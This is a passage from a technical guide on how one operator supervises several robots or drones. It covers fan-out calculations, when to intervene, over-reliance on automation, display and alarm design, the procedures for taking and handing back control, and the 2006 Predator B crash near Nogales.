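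Suppose each survey drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. Each drone goes through a 75-second cycle and takes up 15/75, or 20%, of the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this fraction the robot attention demand. Dividing 1 by it gives the fan-out, the number of robots that would fill all the operator's time:

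fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Here NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. For the survey drones, the result is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While one drone works alone for 60 seconds, the operator has time to help four others, and the "plus one" counts the first drone.

Each of these drones takes up 20% of the operator's time, so five would leave none free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse when people were busy more than 70% of the time. By this standard, the survey operator's four drones are one too many, because they take up 80% of the operator's time, while three would take up 60%.

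Designers can raise the fan-out by lengthening the neglect time, but this isn't always useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go longer without attention simply because it takes longer to get into trouble. If flying at half speed doubled the neglect time to 120 seconds, the fan-out would rise from five to nine, but nine drones at half speed would survey less ground than five at full speed.

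Making the robot more capable avoids this problem. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, developed software for robots that drive on pavements. A person can type an instruction, sketch a path or draw an arrow, and the software steers the robot. It reduced the frequency of takeovers by more than 44% under similar conditions. If the survey drones improved as much, each would need help about every 134 seconds instead of every 75, and the fan-out would be almost nine. This assumes that the remaining problems would still take 15 seconds to solve, but they could easily take longer, since better software tends to leave the operator with the harder cases.

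Neglect time is difficult to measure because it depends partly on the operator. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by placing simulated robots at random and timing how long they kept making progress. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone. People saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early, or didn't trust it to solve small problems and gave it shorter tasks.

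*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, both gave overestimates. The overestimate grows as what the operator believes moves further from the robot's real ability. For example, an operator who checks a reliable drone every 20 seconds benefits little from its ability to work alone for 60.

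### Waiting and reorientation

Interaction time also tends to grow with team size. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. An operator with one robot hardly needs the first two steps. The 15 seconds for the survey drone may be too low if the designer measured it with only one drone in the air.

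Cummings and Mitchell add the time that robots spend waiting for help:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the waiting time. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time an operator takes to understand a robot's situation again (reorientation) as part of interaction time.

If reorientation adds 5 seconds to the survey operator's 15, the fan-out falls from 5 to 60/20 + 1 = 4. If each drone also waits an average of 10 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

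To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. They had to change the drones' plans 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another. The participants used one of four planning displays, ranging from a plain table to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

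Including waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Similar reductions would lower the original estimate of five survey drones to between 1.7 and 3.2. The reduction was 36% with the veto system, so automating the weapons didn't remove the problem. Participants still had to change plans when something unexpected happened, and they didn't always notice that they needed to.

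Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, so only making commands faster to enter would not address the main source of delay. Extra advice can add to that delay. Users of one display, which predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them, became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain.

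The revised formula is still rough. It treats a waiting robot like one receiving help, although a waiting robot doesn't occupy the operator in the same way. Waiting time also depends on the number of robots, which the formula is supposed to estimate. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

### When several robots need help at once

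Real problems occur at irregular times, but the basic fan-out estimate works only if the robots need help one at a time. With five survey drones, a different drone would have to need help every 15 seconds, just as the operator finished with the previous one.

Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose problems arise at random, with the same averages of 60 seconds between them and 15 seconds to solve each one, and both times follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption for such calculations. The results are as follows.

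| Number of drones | Chance that the operator is busy when a drone needs help | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 38% | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 55% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 69% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 94% | 49 seconds |

With four drones, the average wait is 12 seconds, which is also how long the drone heading for the boundary takes to reach it. The operator might keep all four surveying productively for an hour and still be unable to prevent that accident. Fan-out measures how much routine work an operator can keep going, so a designer has to check the time to harm separately. An operator can reduce the danger by helping the most urgent drone first, but only if the display clearly shows which one that is.

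The table also assumes that the drones' problems are independent. A gust of wind or radio interference can affect every drone at the same moment, as the light-show accidents in Melbourne and Sydney showed. If all four survey drones need 15 seconds of help at once, the last waits 45 seconds before the operator starts on it. A little spare capacity won't solve this, but the button that pauses all four drones would give the operator some time.

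### How many robots people have supervised

Experiments have found very different limits on how many vehicles one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations with limits ranging from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Chen and colleagues report limits of 16 missiles in one study and 17 aircraft in research on air traffic control. A missile that follows its own route and occasionally needs a new target demands much less attention than a robot that gets stuck in corners.

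An operator can also do better with fewer robots than with the largest team available. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a building. Their score after eight minutes was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside. They scored best with four to six robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots left inside kept rising with team size.

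People with eight robots could have matched the six-robot score by leaving two outside, but only three participants used fewer robots than they had. Most sent in too many and then had to rush them out in the final minute. The number of robots an operator can manage therefore depends partly on knowing when to leave some unused.

Without a waiver, US rules for small drones allow one person to fly or supervise only one aircraft at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun granting waivers to police forces and utilities. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article from a drone manufacturer, reports that in September 2025 the FAA allowed a pilot in the Las Vegas police to oversee up to four drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January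 2026, and 12 more public safety agencies followed under a faster process.

Many of the uses Skydio describes need little simultaneous attention. For example, a pilot may send a fresh drone to relieve one with a low battery while software flies the first one home. Permission to oversee four drones doesn't show that a pilot could rescue all four at once. The rules may soon change again. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version of its proposed Part 108 rule.

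Delivery companies have a commercial reason to want much larger drone teams. Julie Adams, a computer scientist quoted in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, argues that large-scale drone delivery makes business sense but will require one person to be responsible for many aircraft.

Adams's evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA to develop swarms of air and ground robots for cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the programme's final field exercise, held in November 2021 at an army training site built to resemble a town. One commander at a time directed a swarm of about 100 robots through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from physical and speech measurements and a model of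 visual workload. It classified only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

This is far above the limits found in most simulations, mainly because the commanders rarely dealt with robots one by one. They loaded plans prepared before the mission and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software then chose nearby robots with the right cameras, and drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements. A commander who has divided 100 robots into six groups usually supervises six things, so fan-out limits the number of groups, at least until a single robot needs individual help.

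The exercise involved only two commanders, who were trained to use the system and belonged to the team that developed it. The robots were small and cheap, with one model costing about $750, so the mission could continue if some were lost. A delivery company can't treat a drone over a street as expendable. The commanders' overload figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how quickly they could have found and stopped one robot that was about to hurt someone.

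The number of robots may also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026) tested the effect of such changes on 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Changing the number of drones by two or four between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, participants were less accurate than when it stayed the same.

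Workload ratings followed a different pattern. After a small decrease in the number of drones, ratings tended to remain higher than usual for the new number, as if people hadn't yet recovered from the larger group. After a small increase, they tended to be the same as usual or lower. Neither effect appeared when the change was large.

Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than supervising a real mission, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could often report a lost drone automatically. But their results suggest an easy precaution for shift changes. An operator with eight drones who must take over a colleague's eight could receive them two at a time, pausing after each pair to check where the new drones are and what they are doing.

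## Deciding during the mission whether to step in

An operator who has time to intervene still has to judge whether intervening would help. Suppose one of the four survey drones has stopped and is hovering beside the crane. Its software may find a way around the crane in a few seconds, or the drone may hover until its battery runs low.

The operator can make two errors. They can leave a drone alone when it is not going to recover, which wastes the rest of its flight, or they can interrupt a drone that was about to recover, which takes attention away from the other three and may cause a new problem. An operator who steps in as soon as a drone hesitates will rarely make the first error but will often make the second, so how soon to step in depends on how much harm each error does.

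### A threshold for intervening

Let p be the probability that the robot will not recover by itself, s the chance that an intervention works, L the loss that a successful intervention avoids, and C the cost of intervening. On average, it is worth stepping in if

psL > C, or equivalently p > C / (sL).

Suppose the hovering drone has 30 minutes of surveying left, an intervention has an 80% chance of success, and stepping in uses up the equivalent of 2 minutes of surveying. The threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 30), or about 8%, so the operator should step in even if drones in this situation recover by themselves ten times out of eleven.

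The threshold changes a lot with the circumstances:

| Situation | Loss avoided | Chance of success | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 minutes | 80% | 2 minutes | 8% |
| Survey almost finished | 5 minutes | 80% | 2 minutes | 50% |
| Operator unsure how to fix the problem | 30 minutes | 30% | 2 minutes | 22% |
| Another drone also needs attention | 30 minutes | 80% | 6 minutes | 25% |

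An intervention's chance of success depends on the commands available as well as the robot's condition. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for AI-controlled robots, therefore treats recoverability as a property of a robot's state and an intervention together. A drone stuck beside a crane may be easy to rescue with waypoints but impossible to rescue with preprogrammed behaviours alone.

When people are in danger, the threshold is so low that estimating p is pointless. For the drone flying towards the site boundary, suppose a pause takes 1 minute, works 90% of the time and could prevent an injury that we count, very roughly, as 10,000 minutes of lost work. The threshold is then about 1 in 9,000, and nobody can judge a probability that small while watching a map. The operator should pause the drone at once and find out afterwards why it turned.

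### Interventions that do harm

So far, a needless intervention has cost only time, but it can also ruin a mission that would have succeeded. If d is the chance of that happening, the threshold becomes

p > (C/L + d) / (s + d).

In the original example, a 5% chance of doing such harm raises the threshold from 8% to 14%, and a 10% chance raises it to 19%.

When the overhead of intervening is negligible, this reduces to p > d / (s + d). *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on AI agents doing tasks in software. A second AI model watched each agent and estimated its risk of failure, and if the risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned it. Given one failing example and one successful one, the second model would assign the failing one a higher risk about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of research questions, the interventions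 cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

The interventions helped slightly on simulated household chores, which the agents nearly always failed. In a trial of 50 chores, one agent failed 89% of the time by itself. Intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded, so it helps only when the agent's failure rate is above about 82%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small trial like this before deploying any automatic intervention. A drone operator could run a similar trial with rehearsed faults, although a person's interventions may be much less disruptive than these.

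Bad interventions can also reduce a robot's performance. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI supervisor oversaw the software controlling a robot. The robot failed 11 tasks under supervision that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In one, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn, possibly because of a false alarm. In three others, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. Some of these runs may already have been going wrong, but the gripper failures show that a faulty takeover tool can make an intervention fail regardless of the operator's judgement.

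### When to wait for more evidence

Waiting a little longer often shows whether a robot will recover. Suppose 60% of drones that stop beside the crane start moving again within 20 seconds and the rest never do. The operator can step in immediately or wait 20 seconds and step in only if the drone is still hovering.

Waiting avoids a needless 2-minute intervention 60% of the time, which saves an average of 1.2 minutes. In the other 40% of cases, it delays the rescue by 20 seconds, which adds an average of 0.13 minutes. Waiting is clearly better, even though the 40% chance of failure is far above the 8% threshold. The threshold applies to the choice between stepping in now and never stepping in, so an operator who could also step in later needs to compare stepping in now with waiting.

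The result changes if the problem gets harder to fix during the wait. If 20 seconds of hovering reduced the chance of a successful rescue from 80% to 70%, waiting would lose another 1.2 minutes on average (0.4 × 0.1 × 30) and would no longer be worthwhile. There is usually time to wait when a robot is resting safely on the ground, but not when it is drifting, overheating or sinking into sand.

Waiting is also pointless if nothing the operator could learn would change the decision. If there is no time to wait, the operator should choose a command, such as pause, that works without a diagnosis.

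### Sixteen search missions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) provides the best field evidence on whether operators improve a robot team's results. It covers 16 search-and-rescue exercises based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search tunnels and caves for hidden objects. Four of these were earlier one-hour runs in a cave, in which operators steered robots by hand less than 4% of the time. This made the researchers wonder how much the robots needed an operator.

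They then ran 12 half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane, with three or four ground robots searching for 16 objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. In six missions, the operator could direct the robots freely. In the other six, the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed the objects they reported. The missions formed matched pairs with the same operator and course.

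| Measure | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 square metres | 15,937 square metres |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |
| Average time before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 minute 43 seconds | 1 minute 8 seconds |

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of missions, in which the team with an operator found 14 objects and the robots alone found 7. An obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots alone made little progress beyond it. The operator thought that briefly steering with a joystick or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough. Across the other five pairs, the teams with an operator found 76 objects and the robots alone found 74, though the 74 appears to include two objects reported after time ran out. In one of those pairs, both teams found everything,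 and the robots alone finished about four minutes sooner.

Most of the helpful interventions were small. Operators guided robots through tight gaps, sent them to areas they had missed and moved them away from dangerous ground. They steered by joystick for only about two minutes per mission and otherwise mainly gave the robots priorities or tasks. Operators found this more demanding than watching, and one pointed out that they could do nothing else while holding the joystick.

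Other interventions were unnecessary or harmful. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the team distrusted the robots and took over, causing the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. Another admitted to intervening more often when in a bad mood. After watching the robots explore alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less in future.

The study had only two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, so it can't show how less experienced people would do. The operators also always did the mission with interventions first, so they had already seen the course when the robots explored alone. This may partly explain why they reviewed objects faster when the robots were alone. Safety staff with emergency-stop buttons followed the robots in every mission, so the small difference in safety incidents means little.

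### Novices and experienced operators

A later study from CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind that robot team, included people with much less experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Eleven were novices, 11 had intermediate experience and only five were experienced.

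Every participant watched the same recording of the robot in each tunnel system and could intervene once, by placing a waypoint. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much more of the tunnels the robot would have explored. They compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at a place they had chosen.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave the robot longer to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time.

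The robot explored significantly more after interventions by experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone, but there was no significant difference after interventions by novices. Novices often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, and in one scenario both they and the intermediate group sent it into a narrow tunnel. The novices' problem was partly the quality of their commands. By the rule above, someone whose interventions seldom work should have a higher threshold for stepping in, yet the novices stepped in sooner.

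In the third scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long, already explored tunnel over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The others used their one intervention while the robot was doing well.

Confidence was a poor guide to ability. Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2.

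All comparisons with the experienced group are uncertain because the group was small. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Allowing only one intervention may have changed behaviour, since a real operator can correct a bad waypoint by setting a new one.

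### Over-reliance

Over-reliance, the opposite of stepping in too early, means following or trusting automation without checking it enough. Reliable automation encourages it because checking rarely reveals an error. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

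In the simulated battle run by Rovira and colleagues (2007), wrong recommendations were more harmful when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes the four kinds of help they received. One listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the decision to the participant. The other three ranked all the pairings, showed the best three, or showed only the best one.

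All three kinds of recommendation improved accuracy more than the plain list did when the advice was right, but harmed it when the advice was wrong. This was true even of ranking every option, which kept the right answer on the screen.

The more reliable aid can still be preferable even if its wrong advice does more damage. Suppose the better aid is wrong in 20 of 100 decisions and the worse one in 40, and people follow 70% of the better aid's wrong recommendations and 40% of the worse one's. The better aid would cause 14 errors and the worse one 16, although people would catch a smaller share of the better aid's wrong recommendations.

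Removing recommendations also has drawbacks. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. With recommendations, they decided faster and more accurately overall, but were worse at telling whether the information on the display was correct. Extra information about the vehicles significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

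Recommendations probably make sense for routine decisions about the survey drones, such as which one to recharge first. If a decision could hurt someone and there is time, the display could show the facts a few seconds before the recommendation. This would give operators a chance to form their own view, but designers would need to test whether operators do so.

### What the display should show

A transparent display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent displays. With more transparency, situation awareness either improved or stayed the same, and workload rose in only two experiments. Performance often improved, but not consistently. Most of the experiments used people who weren't experts in the task.

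Nuclear plant operators reported better situation awareness when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why, but not when they only learned what had failed. Drone operators' awareness improved when they could see a drone's past, present and planned path. In another nuclear experiment, operators noticed fewer problems with the plant when the automation's activities appeared on separate screens. This information is therefore probably best shown on the display that operators already watch.

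In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants open the details when they wanted them, an approach that might avoid clutter. The aid they tested was right 80% of the time. Participants chose the detailed display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they used the aid's advice no more accurately than with a fixed display. Raising the stakes did not make them ask for more detail. In a combined analysis of the team's experiments, always showing the detail improved accuracy, saved time and reduced workload.

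More detail can also make people more inclined to agree with the automation, including when it is wrong. Not every added detail helps. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, for example, found no such improvement from showing how confident the automation was.

The operator of the survey drones needs information that helps them judge whether a drone will recover and what could happen if it doesn't. For each drone, the map could show its planned path, the reason for its last manoeuvre, how long it has gone without progress and how many seconds remain before it reaches the boundary. The map should also show how old the data is, because a drone whose position has stopped updating may appear to be hovering.

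### Alarms and false alarms

An alarm is worth acting on if the chance of failure once it sounds is above the intervention threshold. With a threshold of 8%, the operator should respond even to an alarm that is false nine times out of ten. But people who have just dealt with nine false alarms may ignore the tenth.

Designers can reduce this problem by making false alarms quicker to dismiss. If a camera view opens with the alarm, the operator may need only a few seconds. Designers can also filter out repeated alarms about the same object. The search robots in Brisbane used very sensitive object detectors, which produced many false reports. Their software tracked each object's location so that one doubtful helmet did not generate a stream of messages.

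Alarms also need testing on the real robot. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes software that predicts when a robot steering a wire through blood vessels will fail. In simulation, it detected more than 99% of failures. In a physical laboratory model, its risk estimate rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs, often past the 50% level that triggered a warning. A surgeon who trusted those warnings might have withdrawn the wire unnecessarily.

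Missing alarms are just as important. In the Brisbane study, an operator could tell that a robot's motor had failed only by noticing that the robot hadn't moved. A simple alarm for lack of progress would have helped.

### When the robot requests help

When a robot asks for help, the operator does not have to notice every problem. In the study, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred being asked to deciding for themselves when to intervene. This preference seemed stronger among novices, but the effect of experience was not statistically significant.

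The simplest systems request help after a fixed time. The basic version in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. Such rules are easy to understand, but they don't account for whether the robot is likely to free itself or whether a person could help.

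The researchers therefore trained software on 134 simulated missions to request help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and an intervention was likely to lead to progress. The software estimates both likelihoods, which are much like the p and s in the intervention threshold. In simulations and in tests with a physical robot, it sent fewer unnecessary alerts than the fixed rules, and the robot explored more per alert. It helped novices without making experts' results worse.

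In the training data, an intervention counted as helpful if the robot explored much more ground afterwards, even if it would have done so without help. The software may therefore overestimate the value of help in places where robots often recover on their own.

A robot also can't request help with a problem it doesn't detect. A survey drone following a mistyped waypoint would report nothing wrong as it flew towards the boundary. Operators who get used to waiting for requests may stop looking for such errors, so they still need to check every drone regularly.

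A useful request would include the problem, what the robot has already tried, how long the operator has to answer and what the robot will do if no answer comes. "Path blocked by crane, two detours failed, returning to base in 60 seconds" would help the operator much more than "Help needed".

### How much training operators need

Training should continue until operators reach a set standard, because people learn at different speeds. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, trained 20 people to drive a simulated search robot and switch between joystick and autonomous control. Participants could not start the experiment until they had completed a practice course within a time limit and without a collision, while handling a distracting task and faulty sensor readings. This took 20 to 25 minutes.

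The participants then repeated the same mission five times. Their average time fell from 291 to 281 seconds and was still falling at the end of the session, which lasted about 75 minutes. An experienced operator took 272 or 273 seconds. A short course can therefore be enough for basic competence at a simple driving task, but it doesn't bring people to their best performance, and learning to operate a team of real drones would take longer.

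Operators have to recognise unexpected faults as well as handle the controls. The experiment did not test whether participants could recognise such faults, because they knew that the sensor would fail at some point. Operators need to practise with unexpected faults, including ones that the robot does not report, and with long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

Operators also need to learn when to leave a robot alone. Even with years of experience, the Brisbane operators changed their opinion of the robots after watching them work without help, and one recommended the same exercise for new operators. A trainer could pause recordings of robots in difficulty, have trainees estimate the chance of recovery, and then show what happened. A trainee who puts the chance of recovery at 90% in cases where only half of the robots recover will leave too many failing robots alone.

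### Signs that call for intervention

The following checklist is for robots that can usually hold their position safely, such as the survey drones. Teams should adapt it to their own robots and rehearse it before a mission. If signs from more than one row appear, the operator should follow the lowest row that applies.

| Response | Signs |
|---|---|
| Pause | The robot makes a manoeuvre that the operator can't explain; its camera and map position disagree; it is approaching people or a boundary; it requests help that the operator can't give yet |
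| Correct, with a new waypoint, task or brief takeover | The cause is clear and the robot still responds normally; it keeps repeating an attempt that has failed; it has made no progress for longer than it usually takes to recover; it is doing the wrong task well |
| Stop the mission, by landing or another safe state | The robot ignores a pause or can't hold its position; it reports a failing motor, battery or navigation system; a correction has made the problem worse; the operator can no longer keep people clear of it |

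## Taking control and handing it back

One of the four survey drones has hovered beside the crane for longer than it usually takes to recover, so the operator has decided to steer it past by hand. The steering may take only 20 seconds, but the operator also has to take control from the software first and then return it. A mistake during either handover can do more damage than the problem that prompted the takeover.

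### Taking control

The operator first stabilizes the robot by pausing the survey drone or having a fixed-wing aircraft circle at a safe height. If the robot can't stay stable, the display will show it drifting or losing height, and the operator should usually land it instead of taking control.

Next, the operator finds out which mode the robot is in, meaning the software state that determines how it responds to commands. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the robot is in one mode and it is in another. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) shows that the abort button on the British Army's Watchkeeper drone makes this mistake easy. If the crew press it before the landing sequence begins, the aircraft stays on its current route. If they press it during the approach, the aircraft climbs away for another attempt. If they press it once the aircraft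 is rolling freely along the runway, the aircraft carries on with the landing.

The usual sign of mode confusion is that a valid command produces an unexpected result. Many people would resend the command, which may only produce another unexpected result.

The operator also has to check for commands the robot received but hasn't yet carried out, including those it stores for emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a pilot of a Predator B, a large surveillance drone, who set the altitude it should fly at if it lost its command link but didn't raise this setting when the drone moved to an area that required more height. Such a mistake has no visible effect until the link fails, so the operator can find it beforehand only by reading the stored instructions.

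The operator then matches the controls to what the robot is already doing. If a drone needs half throttle to hover and the throttle lever is at zero, the drone will drop as soon as the lever becomes active. When a mismatch causes a sudden change at the moment of transfer, the best response is often to switch straight back, if the previous controls still work.

The operator should take control only at this point. The drone should report that it is under manual control, and the operator can test this with a small movement, such as half a metre to the left. If nothing happens, the operator doesn't have control. If the drone moves and then slides back, the planner is probably still sending commands. In a crew, the person taking over should say so aloud and wait for a reply, so that two people don't steer at once or each assume that the other is steering.

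### Acting and returning control

The operator should use a takeover only for the problem that prompted it. Once past the crane, the operator may be tempted to finish the strip by hand while requests from the other three drones go unanswered. Choosing an end point beforehand, such as the first clear stretch beyond the crane, helps avoid this.

The operator then records where the drone went, which part of the strip it missed, which settings changed, and why the takeover was necessary. Software can log the commands and positions, but a person has to supply the reasons. If the record is incomplete, operators on the next shift may not know why a drone has a new speed limit.

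The operator uses this record to update the drone's plan, then checks the route on the map before releasing control. If the old plan is still active, the drone may fly back to the crane, where it departed from the strip. The operator can see this in the planned path before the drone moves.

To return control, the operator brings the drone to a hover, gives the command and waits for the drone to report that its software has control. Letting go of the joystick isn't enough, because a drone still in manual mode will keep hovering. An operator who has turned to another drone may not notice for some time.

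Finally, the operator watches the drone until it completes the first part of the plan that the takeover affected. It should fly to the correct place at a normal speed and start taking pictures again. If it repeats a finished section or skips an unfinished one, the operator should pause it and correct the plan.

### What the robot doesn't know

After a person has taken over part of a task, updating the plan is difficult because the robot lacks information about how its surroundings have changed and which steps the person has finished. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, a 1997 paper by Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center, described this problem. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the next step relies on or, more commonly, left a tool at a slightly different angle from the one in the robot's plan.

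Kortenkamp and colleagues kept the robot's monitoring software running while a person had control, instead of having the robot scan everything before it resumed, which takes a lot of time and computing. Their design separated the monitoring software from the software that moved the robot, so a person could take over movement without switching off the monitoring. The robot could then mark each step as done when the person completed it. When it resumed, it rechecked only what the person's actions were likely to have changed. The researchers also wanted people to be able to tell the robot about changes that its sensors couldn't detect.

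In an example from a simulated space station, a person takes over to make the robot's left arm grasp a light, but commands the right arm by mistake, and it picks up a fire extinguisher. The software doesn't count the step as finished because the left arm hasn't grasped anything. The person notices the mistake and uses the left arm, and the robot carries on with the task.

The robot's right arm is still holding the extinguisher. The robot has a record of this only because its designers programmed it to check its other arms after a manual grasp. The operator can therefore command it to put the extinguisher away. This early system handled the example because someone had anticipated that particular mistake. Designers can't list every change a person might make, so the operator still has to watch the robot when it resumes.

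On the survey site, the software could track the drone during a takeover and mark off the ground its camera had covered. But it would have no record that the operator had promised the crane driver to keep the drones 30 metres away. Unless the operator adds that distance to the plan, the next strip could take the drone back towards the crane.

### Intervention interfaces

An intervention interface is a set of controls for making temporary changes to an automated process. Herrmann illustrates the need for one with emergency braking systems in trucks. Cars joining a motorway can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. A better control would suspend the system for a set time and signal when it was active again.

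An emergency stop is a poor substitute for a control that pauses and resumes a mission. Restarting a machine after an emergency stop can be slow and expensive, so people avoid using it and let a bad process continue or find a way to work around it. Operators are probably more willing to pause a drone early if they know they can resume its mission with one command.

Herrmann wants interventions to be quick to start and end, with controls as accessible as an emergency stop. The operator should be able to see what an intervention would do before starting it, and to restore the robot's earlier settings without having to remember them. The operator and anyone else affected should be able to tell who is in control before, during and after the intervention. On the survey site, a coloured light on each drone could show the crane driver which one was under manual control.

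Herrmann also wants the system to record each intervention, because repeated takeovers in the same place are a reason to change the robot's plan permanently.

Automatic resumption needs more caution with a moving robot than with a truck's braking system. If a timer restarted the survey while the operator was still steering around the crane, the drone could hit it. When the timer runs out, the drone should hover and prompt the operator to confirm that they have finished. Undo can restore a setting such as an old speed limit, but it can't reverse a physical loss such as a drone falling into a harbour.

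Herrmann acknowledges that no one has yet derived these requirements from experiments, partly because rare problems are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Accident investigations provide some of the missing evidence.

### The Predator B near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone with a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan was patrolling the Arizona border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera.

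Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. At the pilot's console, the lever's forward position kept the engine running and its middle position cut off the fuel. At the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle.

The pilot's console froze, so the pilot decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers first and to have a second pilot at the other console. The pilot, who later reported being in a hurry, did neither. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), control switched to the camera console at 3:32:57 and the fuel cut off. An engine failure warning appeared four seconds later.

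The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why. A technician in the control station recalled that the pilot concluded the second console had frozen too. The console was working, but its main display wasn't showing engine data, which camera operators don't use. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant they had lost the satellite link.

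The crew then switched off the ground transmitter, which would have made sense if both consoles had frozen. They wanted the aircraft to begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset route. But its engine had stopped, so it kept descending until the ground station could no longer reach it. It had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and its automatic ignition system could not restart the engine without that link. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

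The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis. Data recording continued for about two minutes after the warning, so the pilot had some time to diagnose the problem.

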